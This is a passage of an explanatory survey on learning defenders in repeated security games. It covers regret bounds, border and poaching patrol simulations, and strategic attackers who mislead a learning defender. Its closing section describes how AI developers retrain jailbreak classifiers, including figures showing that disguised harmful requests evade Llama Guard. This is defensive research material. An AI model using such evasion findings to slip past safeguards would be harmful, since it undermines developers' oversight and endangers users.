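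With ten guards and 100 targets, this guarantees a tenth of the ideal reward. But a defender who sends her guards to ten random targets every day, without learning anything, also collects a tenth on average, with nothing subtracted. The ratio is therefore a weak guarantee, and the regret bound is more useful.

### How it performed in simulation

Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm over 1,000 rounds with 100 targets, ten guards, random payoffs and 1, 5 or 15 attacks per round. They used five kinds of attacker:

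- one who strikes at random;
- one who plays the mixture of attacks that is worst for the defender;
- one who always strikes the targets that would suit him best against her best commitment;
- one who best-responds to the average of her past patrols;
- one who responds to that average imperfectly, choosing better targets more often but not always.

Xu and colleagues compared their algorithm with two other methods. One was Neu and Bartók's version, which has no uniform patrols. The other fitted a model called SUQR to the past attacks and played the best coverage against it. De Nittis and Trovò explain that SUQR assumes the attacker scores each target by a weighted sum of its coverage, his reward and his penalty, then chooses higher-scoring targets more often. Unlike Xu and colleagues' algorithm, the SUQR method requires knowing the attacker's payoffs.

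The new algorithm's average regret fell steadily against all five attackers. Neu and Bartók's version failed to converge within 1,000 rounds against the attacker who always strikes the same targets and the one who best-responds to past patrols. An attacker who always strikes the same targets should be easy to catch, so this failure shows how badly a reward-collecting learner can get stuck without uniform patrols. SUQR did slightly better than the new algorithm against the random attacker and the imperfect responder, but was not clearly better against the others. In the hardest cases, with 15 attacks per round, the new algorithm's regret was still about 1.2 per round at the end.

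These results come from one randomly chosen game for each number of attacks. Xu and colleagues say that the curves looked much the same in other games and that averaging them would have hidden the convergence. A bigger limitation is that the simulations measure external regret and none of the attackers responds to the coverage in the current round, so they can't show what the defender loses by failing to influence the attacker's choices.

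### What external regret leaves out

A small example shows how large that loss can be. One guard protects two targets. The attacker gains the same amount from attacking either target if it is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. An attack on an unguarded target gives the defender a payoff of −1 at target 1 and −0.1 at target 2.

Suppose she covers each target with probability 1/2, and 1 attack in 11 hits target 1. Her average loss is

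1/2 · (1/11 · 1 + 10/11 · 0.1) = 1/11,

or about 0.091 per round. A guard who always stood at target 1 would have stopped all the costly attacks and let through all the cheap ones, for a loss of 10/11 · 0.1 = 1/11. A guard who always stood at target 2 would have lost 1/11 · 1, which is the same. No fixed coverage would have done better against these attacks, so her external regret is zero.

But the attacker is indifferent between the targets only because she covers them equally. If she covers target 1 slightly more, he always strikes target 2, and she loses about 0.05 per round. Her Stackelberg regret is therefore about 0.041 per round, or 410 after 10,000 rounds, although she has no regret by the other measure.

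Any algorithm with low external regret ends up in this position if the attacker best-responds to her coverage in every round. He strikes a target only when its coverage is at most 1/2, so she loses an average of at least 0.5 per strike on target 1 and at least 0.05 per strike on target 2. If more than 1 strike in 11 hits target 1, always guarding target 1 would have done better than she did, and if fewer do, always guarding target 2 would have. Low external regret therefore forces the share of strikes on target 1 towards 1/11, where she loses at least 0.091 per round.

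Conversely, a defender with low Stackelberg regret has high external regret in this game. Suppose she covers target 1 with probability 0.51, say, and the attacker always chooses target 2. Against the same attacks, a guard who always stood at target 2 would have stopped every one, so her external regret is about 0.05 per round. But if she moved the guard there, the attacker would switch to target 1. No algorithm can keep both kinds of regret low in this game.

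With two targets, the defender's loss is at most about twice what it could be, but the gap widens with more targets. Suppose the attacker values ten targets equally, and the defender loses 1 if he strikes any of the first nine unguarded but only 0.01 if he strikes the tenth unguarded. By the same reasoning, if she has low external regret, she loses at least 0.083 per round. She could lose only about 0.009 by guarding the tenth target slightly less than the others, which would draw every attack there.

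The learner's coverage is almost right in both examples. *Combining online learning and equilibrium computation in security games* (Klíma, Lisý and Kiekintveld, 2015) cites a proof that, in a large class of security games, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at the same time. The learner lacks the small shift in coverage that would lead an indifferent attacker to choose the target she prefers, and nothing in the recorded attacks suggests that she should make it.

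In Balcan and colleagues' halving game, guards never prevent any damage, so every patrol has the same payoff against the recorded attacks. The defender's external regret is therefore zero whatever she does, but her Stackelberg regret is at least T/2.

*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) proves that a similar conflict arises in spam filtering, where senders alter their emails to get past the current filter. In its example, the learner chooses between two filters. Filter A misclassifies 20 percent of emails when senders adapt to it, and filter B misclassifies 25 percent when they adapt to B, so A is the better choice. But B would misclassify only 5 percent of the emails written to get past A, so a learner who almost always uses A has an external regret of 0.15 per email. A learner who almost always uses B has no external regret, because A would misclassify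 90 percent of the emails written to get past B, but her Stackelberg regret is 0.05 per email.

To get low Stackelberg regret, a learner needs some idea of how people would have responded to her other options. Chen, Liu and Podimata assume that a sender can alter an email only up to a known limit. When the learner sees an altered email, she can work out what label many of the other filters would have given it, whatever the sender did. Their algorithm, Grinder, uses this to achieve regret that grows roughly as √T, with a factor that depends on the emails. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes an earlier approach by Dong and colleagues, in which assumptions about the senders make the learner's loss convex, so that standard algorithms work. Both approaches need at least a rough model of the sender.

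Low external regret is enough in two cases. If attackers don't react to coverage, a different coverage would have drawn the same attacks, so the two kinds of regret are equal. In a zero-sum game, the best commitment is a cautious coverage that limits the defender's average loss to a certain level whatever the attacker does, because a best-responding attacker can make her lose at least that much under any coverage. A defender with low external regret does almost as well as this commitment.

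The defender can also guarantee herself the cautious level when the game isn't zero-sum. In the two-target example, she could cover target 1 with probability 10/11 and lose at most 1/11 per round, wherever the attacker strikes. Low external regret gives her nearly the same guarantee without her knowing beforehand what either target is worth. The Coast Guard's analysts sought this kind of protection in Boston, but they had to estimate the damage first.

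Xu and colleagues also give a weak guarantee for zero-sum games, that two players who both use the algorithm will be close to an equilibrium. With 100 targets, ten guards and one attack per round, either player might still gain 0.9 per round by changing strategy, even though payoffs in the game differ by at most 1.

### Patrolling a simulated border

Border patrols face far more attempts than airport police do. The US border agency makes hundreds of thousands of apprehensions a year, according to *Online Learning Methods for Border Patrol Resource Allocation* (Klíma, Kiekintveld and Lisý, 2014). The paper simulates a border with eight zones and one patrol. Ten people try to cross in each of 10,000 rounds, and the patrol catches those who choose its zone but doesn't see the others.

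The two most important learners here are EXP3 and sliding-window UCB. EXP3 is a form of multiplicative weights that estimates rewards by dividing each observed reward by the probability of visiting that zone, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of attacks. Sliding-window UCB goes to the zone with the highest recent average plus a bonus for zones it has seldom visited. Its designers meant it for rewards that change abruptly, not for an opponent who reacts. The table gives the percentage of crossers caught, averaged over 50 runs. The adaptive crossers gradually move towards the zone that looks best given the patrol's past visits.

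| Defender | Crossers with fixed habits | Adaptive crossers |
|---|---|---|
| Random patrols | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| EXP3, 10 percent random patrols | 20.1 | 14.7 |
| EXP3, 70 percent random patrols | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Sliding-window UCB, small bonus, 1,000-round window | 23.1 | 15.9 |
| Sliding-window UCB, large bonus, 5,000-round window | 16.3 | 29.0 |

The settings that work best against one kind of crosser do much worse against the other, and a defender with no model of the attacker doesn't know which kind she faces. Klíma and colleagues chose the settings for their main comparison by testing them against the adaptive crossers, so the 29 percent is what a defender might achieve if she already knew how those crossers adapt.

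UCB's success against these crossers also doesn't make it safe. The simulated crossers look only at how often the patrol visited each zone. UCB is random only when it breaks ties, so smugglers who knew the algorithm and its record could otherwise predict the next patrol and never be caught. EXP3 is designed to withstand opponents with that knowledge, but not when 70 percent of its patrols are random. If a defender wastes a fixed share of her rounds, however long the game lasts, her regret grows in proportion to T.

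Klíma and colleagues (2015) tried to combine learning with expert knowledge. The defender has an estimate of how much crossers value each zone, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each value may be off by up to 0.1. She can play the best commitment computed from these estimates, use EXP3, or combine the two. The simplest combination starts EXP3 with weights based on the computed strategy. Another switches between EXP3 and the computed strategy depending on which seems to be doing better, and the most elaborate does the same with three slightly different estimates.

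With eight zones, one patrol and 1,000 rounds, the switching methods caught more crossers than EXP3 in the first half of the game and about as many by the end. When the crossers' preferences changed every 200 rounds, these methods recovered within 200 rounds, while the computed strategy became useless. But when the preferences never changed, a defender who knew them exactly did better over 10,000 rounds than any of the learners.

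How useful the estimates were depended on how many patrols the defender had. With 20 zones and two patrols, EXP3 caught almost twice as many people as the strategy computed from the faulty estimates, and it also beat the combinations. With eight patrols, the computed strategy beat EXP3, because errors of 0.1 rarely made her leave out an important zone. With one patrol and eight zones, errors of 0.15 or more made the computed strategy worse than random patrols.

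### Poachers and patrol routes

Rangers mostly patrol near their posts and in places that are easy to reach, so their records contain little information about the rest of the park. Ecologists call this the silent victim problem, according to *Don't Put All Your Strategies in One Basket* (Gholami, Yadav and colleagues, 2019). A model trained on such records may send rangers back to the same places.

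Gholami and colleagues adapt Xu and colleagues' algorithm to real patrol routes, which must start and end at a post and pass through neighbouring areas. They treat each combination of place and time as a separate target and link targets that a ranger can reach one after the other. The best patrol is then the path with the highest total estimate, which a computer can find quickly. To explore, the algorithm sends a patrol through a randomly chosen place and time. They call this version MINION-sm. A larger algorithm, MINION, chooses each day between MINION-sm and a patrol planned with a model trained on past data, according to which has done better so far.

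They give a regret bound of the same form as Xu and colleagues', but they only sketch the proof, which relies on the earlier one and so has the same gap. They tested the algorithms in a simulated park with 25 locations, patrols of six steps and 200 rounds. With one poacher, their bound on total regret is about 207, including constants, although the defender can't lose more than 200. The bound therefore guarantees nothing over these 200 rounds, and the evidence for the algorithms comes from the simulations.

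When the poachers ignored the patrols, MINION-sm did better than following the predictive model if the model's attack probabilities were off by an average of 0.2 or 0.4, but worse if they were off by only 0.1. MINION beat both in all these cases. When poachers reacted to past patrols, MINION did worse than MINION-sm because it sometimes followed a model that didn't account for their reactions. Gholami and colleagues invented both the poachers and the model's errors, and they assumed that rangers find every snare in an area they visit.

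*Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2020) uses more realistic data but a simpler attacker. Its lead author, Lily Xu, is not the Xu of the earlier algorithm. Rangers try to find as many snares as possible in a park divided into one-kilometre squares. The model assumes that each square has a fixed chance of yielding a snare for a given amount of patrol effort, and that poachers don't react to the patrols.

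The algorithm, LIZARD, calculates an optimistic estimate for every combination of square and effort, then chooses the plan with the highest total that the available hours allow. It learns quickly because it shares information between squares. It assumes that two squares with similar forest cover, animal density and distance from a river have similar chances of yielding snares, so a patrol in one also narrows the estimate for the other. It also assumes that more effort never finds fewer snares and that no effort finds none.

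In theory, LIZARD's regret grows as T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, if it uses increasingly fine levels of effort over time. Rangers can't follow such instructions, so the practical version has fixed levels and is not strictly no-regret. The theoretical guarantee is again uninformative over realistic periods. With 25 squares and one team, the formula gives a regret of about 2,900 after 500 days, ignoring constants, but the team could expect to find at most 500 snares in that time under the paper's assumptions.

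Lily Xu and colleagues tested LIZARD in a simulator based on patrol records from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They trained a model on the records to predict where rangers would find snares, then treated its predictions as the truth. Each algorithm started with 50 days of simulated patrol history. On their scale, 0 is the result of following that history without learning any more, and 100 is the result of the best possible plan. After 500 days, LIZARD scored between 71 and 93, depending on the number of squares and teams, while MINION scored between −39 and −10.

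This comparison favours LIZARD, whose assumptions match the simulator. MINION explores more because it guards against attackers who may change in any way. Still, the scores show how much this protection can reduce performance in the first year and a half. Lily Xu and colleagues argue that neither MINION nor the algorithm of Haifeng Xu and colleagues performs well within a realistic time, and that park managers may abandon a system that starts badly. Lily Xu's team had planned to send some patrols purely to collect information, until conservation experts told them that rangers didn't have time.

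None of these papers reports a field trial of a learner with a regret guarantee. The border results and those of Gholami and colleagues come from tests against invented attackers, and the Srepok results come from a simulator fitted to past patrols. Rangers have tested patrol plans in real parks, with good results according to Lily Xu and colleagues, but those plans relied on models that predict poaching from past data and had no regret guarantee. In 2020, Xu and colleagues described deployment as the next step for LIZARD.

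Some more recent work has returned to modelling the attacker. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) learns poachers' behaviour with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. It then plans patrols assuming that the poachers' true behaviour lies within a certain distance of the learned model. This protects the defender against moderate errors in the model, but not against an attacker who behaves entirely differently.

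## What if the attacker knows the defender is learning?

The methods for learning a single attacker's preferences assume that each attack reflects what he really wants. An attacker who knows this can strike a target he doesn't want for a few rounds, mislead the defender, and benefit for the rest of the game.

In the running example, the attacker gains 2 at target 1 and 1 at target 2, so he switches targets at p = 2/3. The defender bisects for ten rounds and then plays the lower end of her interval. If he responds honestly, she settles just below 2/3, and he gains about 2/3 per round by attacking target 1.

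Now suppose the attacker pretends to value the targets almost equally, and strikes target 2 whenever p is above 1/2. After p = 0.5, the defender's queries are 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, approaching 1/2. From the third round to the tenth, he strikes target 2 although he would gain more from target 1, and over those eight rounds he gains about 1.2 less than he would have by being honest. But then she settles at p = 1/2, where he strikes target 1 and gains 1 per round, which is enough to make up the loss within four more rounds.

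The defender now loses 1/2 per round instead of 1/3, so her Stackelberg regret is about T/6. She would have done just as well by playing the even split from the start, without learning. She also can't discover the lie afterwards, because at p = 1/2 the attacker really does prefer target 1. He can stop pretending, and his record still looks like that of an attacker who values the targets almost equally.

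### How much a lie can achieve

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same example, except that target 1 is worth 3 to the attacker. By pretending that it is worth 1, he doubles his payoff from 0.75 to 1.5 and the defender's loss from 1/4 to 1/2. The paper proves that the same lie works in general. Whatever the attacker's true payoffs are, he can do no better than to lead the defender to her cautious coverage, which minimizes her worst-case loss.

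The reason is that a defender who believes the lie still plays what she thinks is her best commitment, so she never expects less than her cautious level. The target the attacker strikes must therefore have enough cover to give her at least that level. In the example, her cautious level is a loss of 1/2, so the guard spends at least 1/2 of the time at whichever target the attacker strikes. The cautious coverage gives every target only this minimum, and the attacker gains more when a target has less cover.

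Pretending to gain whatever the defender loses is normally one of the attacker's best lies, so he usually needs little skill to find it. This lie leads the defender to coverage she could have worked out from her own payoffs without observing any attacks, so she gains nothing by learning.

The result assumes that the attacker can imitate any set of payoffs in which he prefers unguarded targets to guarded ones, and that he keeps up the act after the defender has finished learning. It also leaves out what both players lose while she is learning. If he drops the act, a defender who has stopped learning has no defence. In the running example, he could strike target 1 in all ten rounds of bisection, which would lead her to play p = 0.999. He could then strike target 2 in every later round, and she would lose almost 1 per round. Gan, Guo and colleagues set this possibility aside because she would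 notice the change immediately if she kept watching.

Outside security games, a lie can be far more damaging. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which each player has two actions. The leader earns 1 if both players choose their first action and nothing otherwise. The follower's first action pays him 1 if the leader chooses her second action and nothing if she chooses her first. His second action always pays him 0.1. The leader can therefore choose her first action up to 90 percent of the time before he switches to his second, so she earns 0.9 and he earns 0.1. If he pretends that his second action pays 0.99, she can keep him on his first only by choosing hers at most 1 percent of the time. She then earns 0.01 and he earns 0.99.

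Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can lie to bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least the payoff she can guarantee herself, and that he can compute his best lie in polynomial time. The leader can't protect herself by checking that his responses have flat boundaries between convex regions, as real payoffs would produce, because he can get as much from responses that pass the check as from responses that don't.

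A follower's deception can benefit both players. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to like cooperating. The leader then feels safe cooperating too, and both do better than if the follower had been honest.

### Playing the learned commitment differently

An attacker's lie about his type works because he can predict how the defender will respond to it. Gan, Xu and colleagues let the defender commit in advance to a menu listing the coverage she will play for each attacker type she might infer.

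Suppose the defender knows that the attacker is either type A, who switches at 2/3, or type B, who values both targets equally and switches at 1/2. Normally, type A would imitate type B and gain 1 per round. But whenever she seems to face type B, she can play slightly above 1/2 instead of slightly below it. A real type B then strikes target 2, and she loses about 1/2, which is no worse than before. A type A attacker who imitates type B must also strike target 2, and he gains only about 1/2, less than the 2/3 he would get by being honest. So type A has no reason to lie, and she loses only 1/3 against him.

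Gan, Xu and colleagues use this trick in an example with two equally likely kinds of poacher. The defender's average payoff is 0 without the trick and 0.2475 with it, almost as much as the 0.25 she would get if the poachers couldn't lie.

The trick leads to larger losses for the defender when the possible types are closer together. If there is also a type who switches at 0.6, type A can imitate him and gain 0.8. To prevent this, the defender could play slightly above 0.6 against that type, but she would then lose 0.6 per round instead of 0.4 when she really faces him. Or she could play slightly below 0.6 against both types and lose 0.4 to type A instead of 1/3.

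The best menu balances such losses across all the types. Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that even approximating the best menu is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games. Security games are easier. Gan, Guo and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for a slightly different aim, maximizing the worst-case ratio of what the defender earns to what she would have earned against an honest attacker.

A menu requires a finite list of attacker types. For a defender who has no such list, Gan, Guo and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb. She plays the learned commitment but shifts it slightly at random, so that the attacker can't be sure which of his equally good targets she will steer him to. She more often picks the targets that are better for her. An honest attacker doesn't mind, because those targets are all worth the same to him. In the running example, the attacker who pretends to switch at 1/2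 would get 0.75 on average instead of 1. That is still more than the 2/3 he would get by being honest, so the rule weakens his incentive to lie but doesn't remove it.

In simulations with 50 targets, ten guards and 100 randomly generated attacker types, a defender who ignored deception lost very little by doing so. When Gan, Guo and colleagues added one type whose gains were exactly the defender's losses, every other type wanted to imitate him, and the defender lost much more by ignoring deception. Their best menu sometimes recovered nearly all of that loss. A real defender's list is quite likely to include such a type, since the Coast Guard's analysts assumed one in Boston.

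These models treat learning as a single step in which the attacker in effect reports a type. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead computes both players' best strategies over a fixed number of rounds. It also finds that a defender who allows for deception can greatly reduce the harm from it. Timing matters in such a game because the attacker gains nothing by deceiving the defender in the last round.

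### Learning too slowly for a lie to pay

Under bisection, even an impatient attacker has a reason to lie, because the defender uses each attack in the very next round. At p = 0.625 in the third round, he can get 0.75 from target 1 or 0.625 from target 2. If he strikes target 1, she tries p = 0.6875 next, where he can get at most 0.6875. If he lies by striking target 2, she tries p = 0.5625, where he can get 0.875. He loses 0.125 by lying but gains 0.1875 one round later, with further gains to come.

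Haghtalab and colleagues, whose Clinch algorithm needs the fewest queries against a myopic attacker, remove the temptation by making the defender wait. They assume that the attacker knows her algorithm and discounts the future, valuing a payoff t rounds away at γᵗ times the same payoff now, where γ is between 0 and 1. He may be impatient, or he may expect to leave the game with probability 1 − γ after each round. In the second case, his discounted horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the number of rounds he expects to stay. The horizon is 10 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 100 rounds for γ = 0.99.

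Suppose his payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the defender uses each observation only after D rounds. Whatever a lie brings him then arrives at least D rounds later, so its value to him today is at most

ε = γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).

The attacker will therefore never give up more than ε in the current round to mislead the defender. To reduce ε to 0.01, she needs a delay of 66 rounds if γ = 0.9, 917 rounds if γ = 0.99, and 11,508 rounds if γ = 0.999.

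Each attack is now a near-best response, worth at most ε less to the attacker than his best target. In the running example, with his payoffs halved to fit the scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.01 strikes the wrong target only when p is within 0.007 of his real switching point, so he can mislead the defender only slightly.

The simplest way to create a delay of D rounds is to run D copies of the learning algorithm in turn. With a delay of 66 rounds, each copy plays once every 66 rounds, so it has waited long enough by its next turn. But each copy has to learn everything on its own, so the defender's regret may be 66 times as large.

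The defender wastes less if she divides the game into batches and, during each batch, uses only what she learned in earlier ones. Haghtalab and colleagues combine this batching with Clinch.

1. Choose a rough accuracy for the first search.
2. In the first round of each batch, play Clinch's next query and record where the attacker strikes.
3. For the rest of the batch, play the best commitment found so far and ignore where he strikes.
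4. When Clinch reaches the chosen accuracy, update the best commitment. Then halve the permitted error, make the batches slightly longer, and search again among the coverages that are still possible.

The attacker has no reason to lie in step 3, because nothing he does there affects the defender's later choices. The defender loses a lot in these rounds only during the first search, when she doesn't yet have a good commitment to play. After that, each search roughly halves her loss per round.

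### Why Clinch tolerates small lies

When a myopic attacker strikes a target, the defender learns that the best coverage, x*, gives that target at least as much cover as she has just tried. If the strike may be ε short of his best response, she can still infer a weaker bound. His payoff at the struck target is within ε of his best payoff, and each unit of cover changes his payoff by at least 1/C, so x* gives that target at least the cover she tried minus Cε. Clinch therefore lowers its bound by Cε.

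In the three-target example, the first query gives each target 0.25 and the attacker strikes target 1. With his payoffs halved as before, C is 4. If ε = 0.01, the defender can correctly conclude only that x* gives target 1 at least 0.21, instead of 0.25.

Methods that search inside a best-response region have more trouble, because near a boundary a slightly dishonest attacker can attack either target. With many targets, the boundaries are large, and the best commitment usually lies on one. Clinch doesn't need the boundaries' locations until its last step, a small shift in cover.

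However, to find every entry of x* to within δ, Clinch needs responses within ε = δ/(33C³n) of the best. With n = 3 targets, C = 4 and δ = 0.01, ε is about 0.0000016. The delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so the defender has to wait 149 rounds instead of 66 if γ = 0.9, and 1,788 instead of 917 if γ = 0.99.

Writing H for the discounted horizon 1/(1 − γ), and W for the minimum width of a region, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that her regret is at most of order

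n log(Cn/W) log T + nH log²(CnH/W).

Apart from the slowly growing factors, the theorem's bound is n(log T + H), where n is the number of targets. The paper's introduction gives the bound as n log T + H, without multiplying H by n. With 100 targets, the H term is 100 times larger in the theorem than in the introduction.

The defender has to know γ to choose the length of the batches. If she doesn't, she can run about log₂ T copies of Clinch at different speeds. The fastest makes a query every second round, the next every fourth, then every eighth, and so on. Each copy keeps the set of coverages it has not ruled out. An attacker may mislead the fast copies, but he gives nearly honest answers to those that are slow enough, so their sets all contain the true x*. To pick a commitment, the defender starts with the slowest copy's set and intersects it with the sets of faster and faster copies,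 stopping before the intersection becomes empty. A misled copy can therefore only narrow the choice within sets that are already correct. Her regret is then of order n log T (H + log T), again ignoring slowly growing factors, so not knowing γ multiplies her regret by about log T.

### When the attacker is patient

All these guarantees weaken as γ approaches 1. In the three-target game with a million rounds, the formula without constants gives a regret bound of about 1,200 for γ = 0.9, 20,000 for γ = 0.99 and 330,000 for γ = 0.999. For γ = 0.9999, the bound exceeds one million, the most the defender could lose, so it guarantees nothing.

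A better algorithm couldn't avoid this entirely. Haghtalab and colleagues also study a seller who posts a price each day to the same buyer without knowing what the goods are worth to him. A patient buyer refuses good offers to bring later prices down. They cite earlier results showing that the seller's regret must grow at least in proportion to the buyer's horizon.

In the running example, suppose the attacker doesn't discount future payoffs and the defender's algorithm has low regret against every honest attacker. She must then play close to 0.51 in nearly every round against an attacker who really switches at 0.51, and she loses about 0.49 per round. A patient type A attacker can imitate him and gain about 0.98 per round. Type A may have an even better plan, but in this game the defender always loses at least half of what he gains, so she still loses at least about 0.49 per round. With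 the right commitment, she would have lost 1/3. So no algorithm can have low regret against both every kind of honest attacker and patient attackers who imitate another type.

An attacker's patience may depend on whom he works for. A lone poacher who expects to move on after ten rounds has little reason to give up gains now to mislead the defender. If he belongs to a gang that will keep hunting in the same park, the gang's time horizon matters more than his. The delay also has a drawback that doesn't appear in the model, where the attacker's real preferences never change. If they did change, the defender would be slow to notice. An AI safeguard with the same delay would also be slow to notice a new kind of jailbreak.

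### Attackers who are learning too

An attacker who deceives the defender over many rounds has to know her learning algorithm, and one who honestly best-responds has to know her coverage. Many real attackers know neither. They see where the guards were on earlier days and adjust, so they may be using no-regret algorithms of their own.

Suppose an attacker in the running example strikes whichever target would have paid more on average so far. The defender could keep her guard at target 2 for 100 rounds. She loses 1 in each round as the attacker strikes target 1, which pays him 200 in total. She then moves the guard to target 1 for the next 200 rounds. Target 2 would now pay him 1 per round, but its total takes 200 rounds to catch up, and until then he keeps attacking target 1, where the guard is. She has lost 100 over 300 rounds, or 1/3 per round.

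She would have lost exactly this much with her best commitment, so the trick gains her nothing. Under mild assumptions, a player who knows the learner's payoffs can always get at least her Stackelberg value, which is what her best commitment earns against a best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that she can't get more if the learner has only two actions. With three or more actions, she sometimes can if the learner is "mean-based", meaning that he rarely chooses actions with a clearly worse average record. Multiplicative weights is mean-based.

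*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a similar trick against a follower who uses UCB, the rule that adds a bonus to seldom-tried actions. The leader first gives the follower high rewards for one action, which raises that action's average. She then switches to a strategy that suits her while he keeps choosing that action. The proof that she gets more than her Stackelberg value covers only games that meet certain conditions. The best plan against a learner can also be very hard to compute. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* bases its hardness proof on Independent Set, a standard hard problem about networks.

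Deng and colleagues show that a more careful attacker, one with no swap regret, can keep the defender from beating her Stackelberg value. Having no swap regret means that he couldn't have done much better by replacing all his strikes on any one target with strikes on another. This is stricter than having no external regret.

Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023), in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, reach the same conclusion for an attacker who forecasts the defender's coverage each round and best-responds to his forecast. They require only that his forecasts are calibrated, meaning that over all the rounds in which he strikes target 1, his average forecast must be close to the average coverage the defender played, and likewise for every other target.

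The proof groups the rounds by the target the attacker struck. Within each group, the defender's payoff is linear in her coverage, so her average payoff depends only on her average coverage. That average coverage is close to the attacker's average forecast, and the target he struck is a best response to that forecast, so she can't have earned much more than her best commitment would have. In the 300-round trick, her guard was at target 1 in two-thirds of the rounds in which the attacker struck it, the same coverage as in her best commitment.

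Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang also show that the defender can reach her Stackelberg value without knowing the attacker's payoffs. She keeps each trial coverage in place long enough for his forecasts to catch up and treats his attacks as near-best responses. She then settles on a commitment far enough from any boundary where his best response changes that small forecasting errors don't make him switch. His forecasts must be calibrated over every long stretch of the game, not just over the whole game, or he might adjust too slowly to her trials. The guaranteed convergence is extremely slow, because the bound includes a term that shrinks as T^(−1/14), ignoring a logarithmic factor, so halving that term takes about 16,000 times as many rounds.

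If the defender knows only that the attacker has no external regret, she can't guarantee even sublinear Stackelberg regret. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) construct two games that differ only in the attacker's payoffs. For every algorithm the defender might use, there is a no-regret attacker who makes her Stackelberg regret grow in proportion to T in one of the two games. Roughly, the attacker can respond misleadingly to any commitment she tries briefly, because this adds little to his total regret, and she can't try bad commitments for long without adding too much to her own.

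The attacker can succeed if she knows more about how the defender learns. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a defender with two actions who improves his payoff at every step, and for one whose learning rule and step sizes she knows. In both cases, she estimates his payoffs from the way he adjusts, then commits to a strategy slightly inside the region where his best response is the action she wants.

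### Attackers who react to the defender

When the attacker can change from round to round, an oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of attackers in advance, while an adaptive adversary chooses each attacker after seeing earlier rounds. Multiplicative weights works against both if the defender learns each attacker's type after the round. The methods for defenders who see only the attack require a sequence fixed in advance.

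Type feedback also protects the defender from the lies described above. She updates her weights according to who attacked, so an attacker can't mislead her by choosing a different target. He would have to disguise his type. Under attack-only feedback she lacks this protection, because her estimates depend on which target he attacked.

Attackers can still react by choosing when to come, so a defender can have low regret and still lose more than she would with a fixed commitment. Suppose type B comes only after a round in which the defender played above 0.6, and type A comes otherwise. If she always played 0.6, she would face only type A and lose 0.4 per round. But a defender with low regret can't keep playing 0.6, because she would have lost only 1/3 per round against the same attackers by playing just below 2/3. If she plays above 0.6, type B starts to arrive, and she ends up losing more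 than 0.4 on average. Her regret is low because it compares her losses with those of fixed commitments against the attackers who actually came, rather than the attackers those commitments would have brought.

Haghtalab and colleagues briefly consider combining a forward-looking buyer with an arbitrary sequence of payoffs in their pricing problem. They note that it is unclear why the buyer would plan ahead for such a sequence, or how to limit the damage from his slightly dishonest answers.

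| Method | What its guarantee allows attackers to react to | Can a false choice of target mislead it? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights with type feedback | Past commitments and the current probabilities | No, if the defender identifies attackers correctly |
| Block method or linear bandits with attack-only feedback | Only the current commitment | Yes |
| Perturbed leader with no model of the attacker | Anything in earlier rounds | It has no notion of a false choice |
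| Clinch with delays | Anything in earlier rounds, plus the defender's algorithm | Only slightly, if the attacker discounts the future enough |

The perturbed-leader method of Xu and colleagues doesn't depend on attackers being honest or patient, but it guarantees the defender only about the payoff she could secure by playing cautiously. A defender who tried to learn an attacker's preferences would end up with about the same payoff if he successfully misled her and kept up the deception.

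## Do AI safeguards already learn from logged jailbreak attempts?

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get an AI model to produce something its safeguards should block. Developers usually respond by logging suspicious conversations, labeling the ones that broke the rules, retraining a classifier or adding a rule, and releasing the updated safeguard, then repeating the process. A defender in a repeated security game similarly changes her coverage after an attack, but she follows a fixed update rule, while a developer's staff usually decide what to change and when.

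Anthropic described a loop of this kind in May 2025, when it announced stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4. It looked for jailbreaks through a bug bounty, classifiers that check conversations afterwards, and partners who track threats. It could then generate artificial attacks similar to a jailbreak it had found and train a new classifier on them. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in enforcement or further classifier training. OpenAI also fixed two software security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them from a US government institute, but retraining a classifier may take longer.

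The idea of relying on quick repairs goes back to "rapid response", a 2024 proposal by Alwin Peng and colleagues. They argued that since no defence stops every jailbreak, developers should aim to block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. Their best method generated many variants of each observed attack and trained a classifier on them. After seeing one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of less similar ones by a factor of more than 15. Researchers have since built systems that automate more of this process, some by changing a model's weights and others by writing rules.

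### Retraining a guard model on each new attack

For *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model. After a focus group with nine of the engineers involved, they concluded that existing guard models usually don't change after training. To see how much this matters, they disguised each of 100 harmful requests in three ways. Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, caught 72 percent of the plain requests, but only 50, 20 and 12 percent under the three disguises.

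AdaptiveGuard is a classifier with 137 million parameters, compared with Llama Guard's 8 billion. It labels each prompt safe or unsafe and measures how far the prompt is from its training data. If the distance is greater than for 99 percent of the training prompts, the system treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and immediately adjusts a small set of added weights, which takes about 0.6 seconds.

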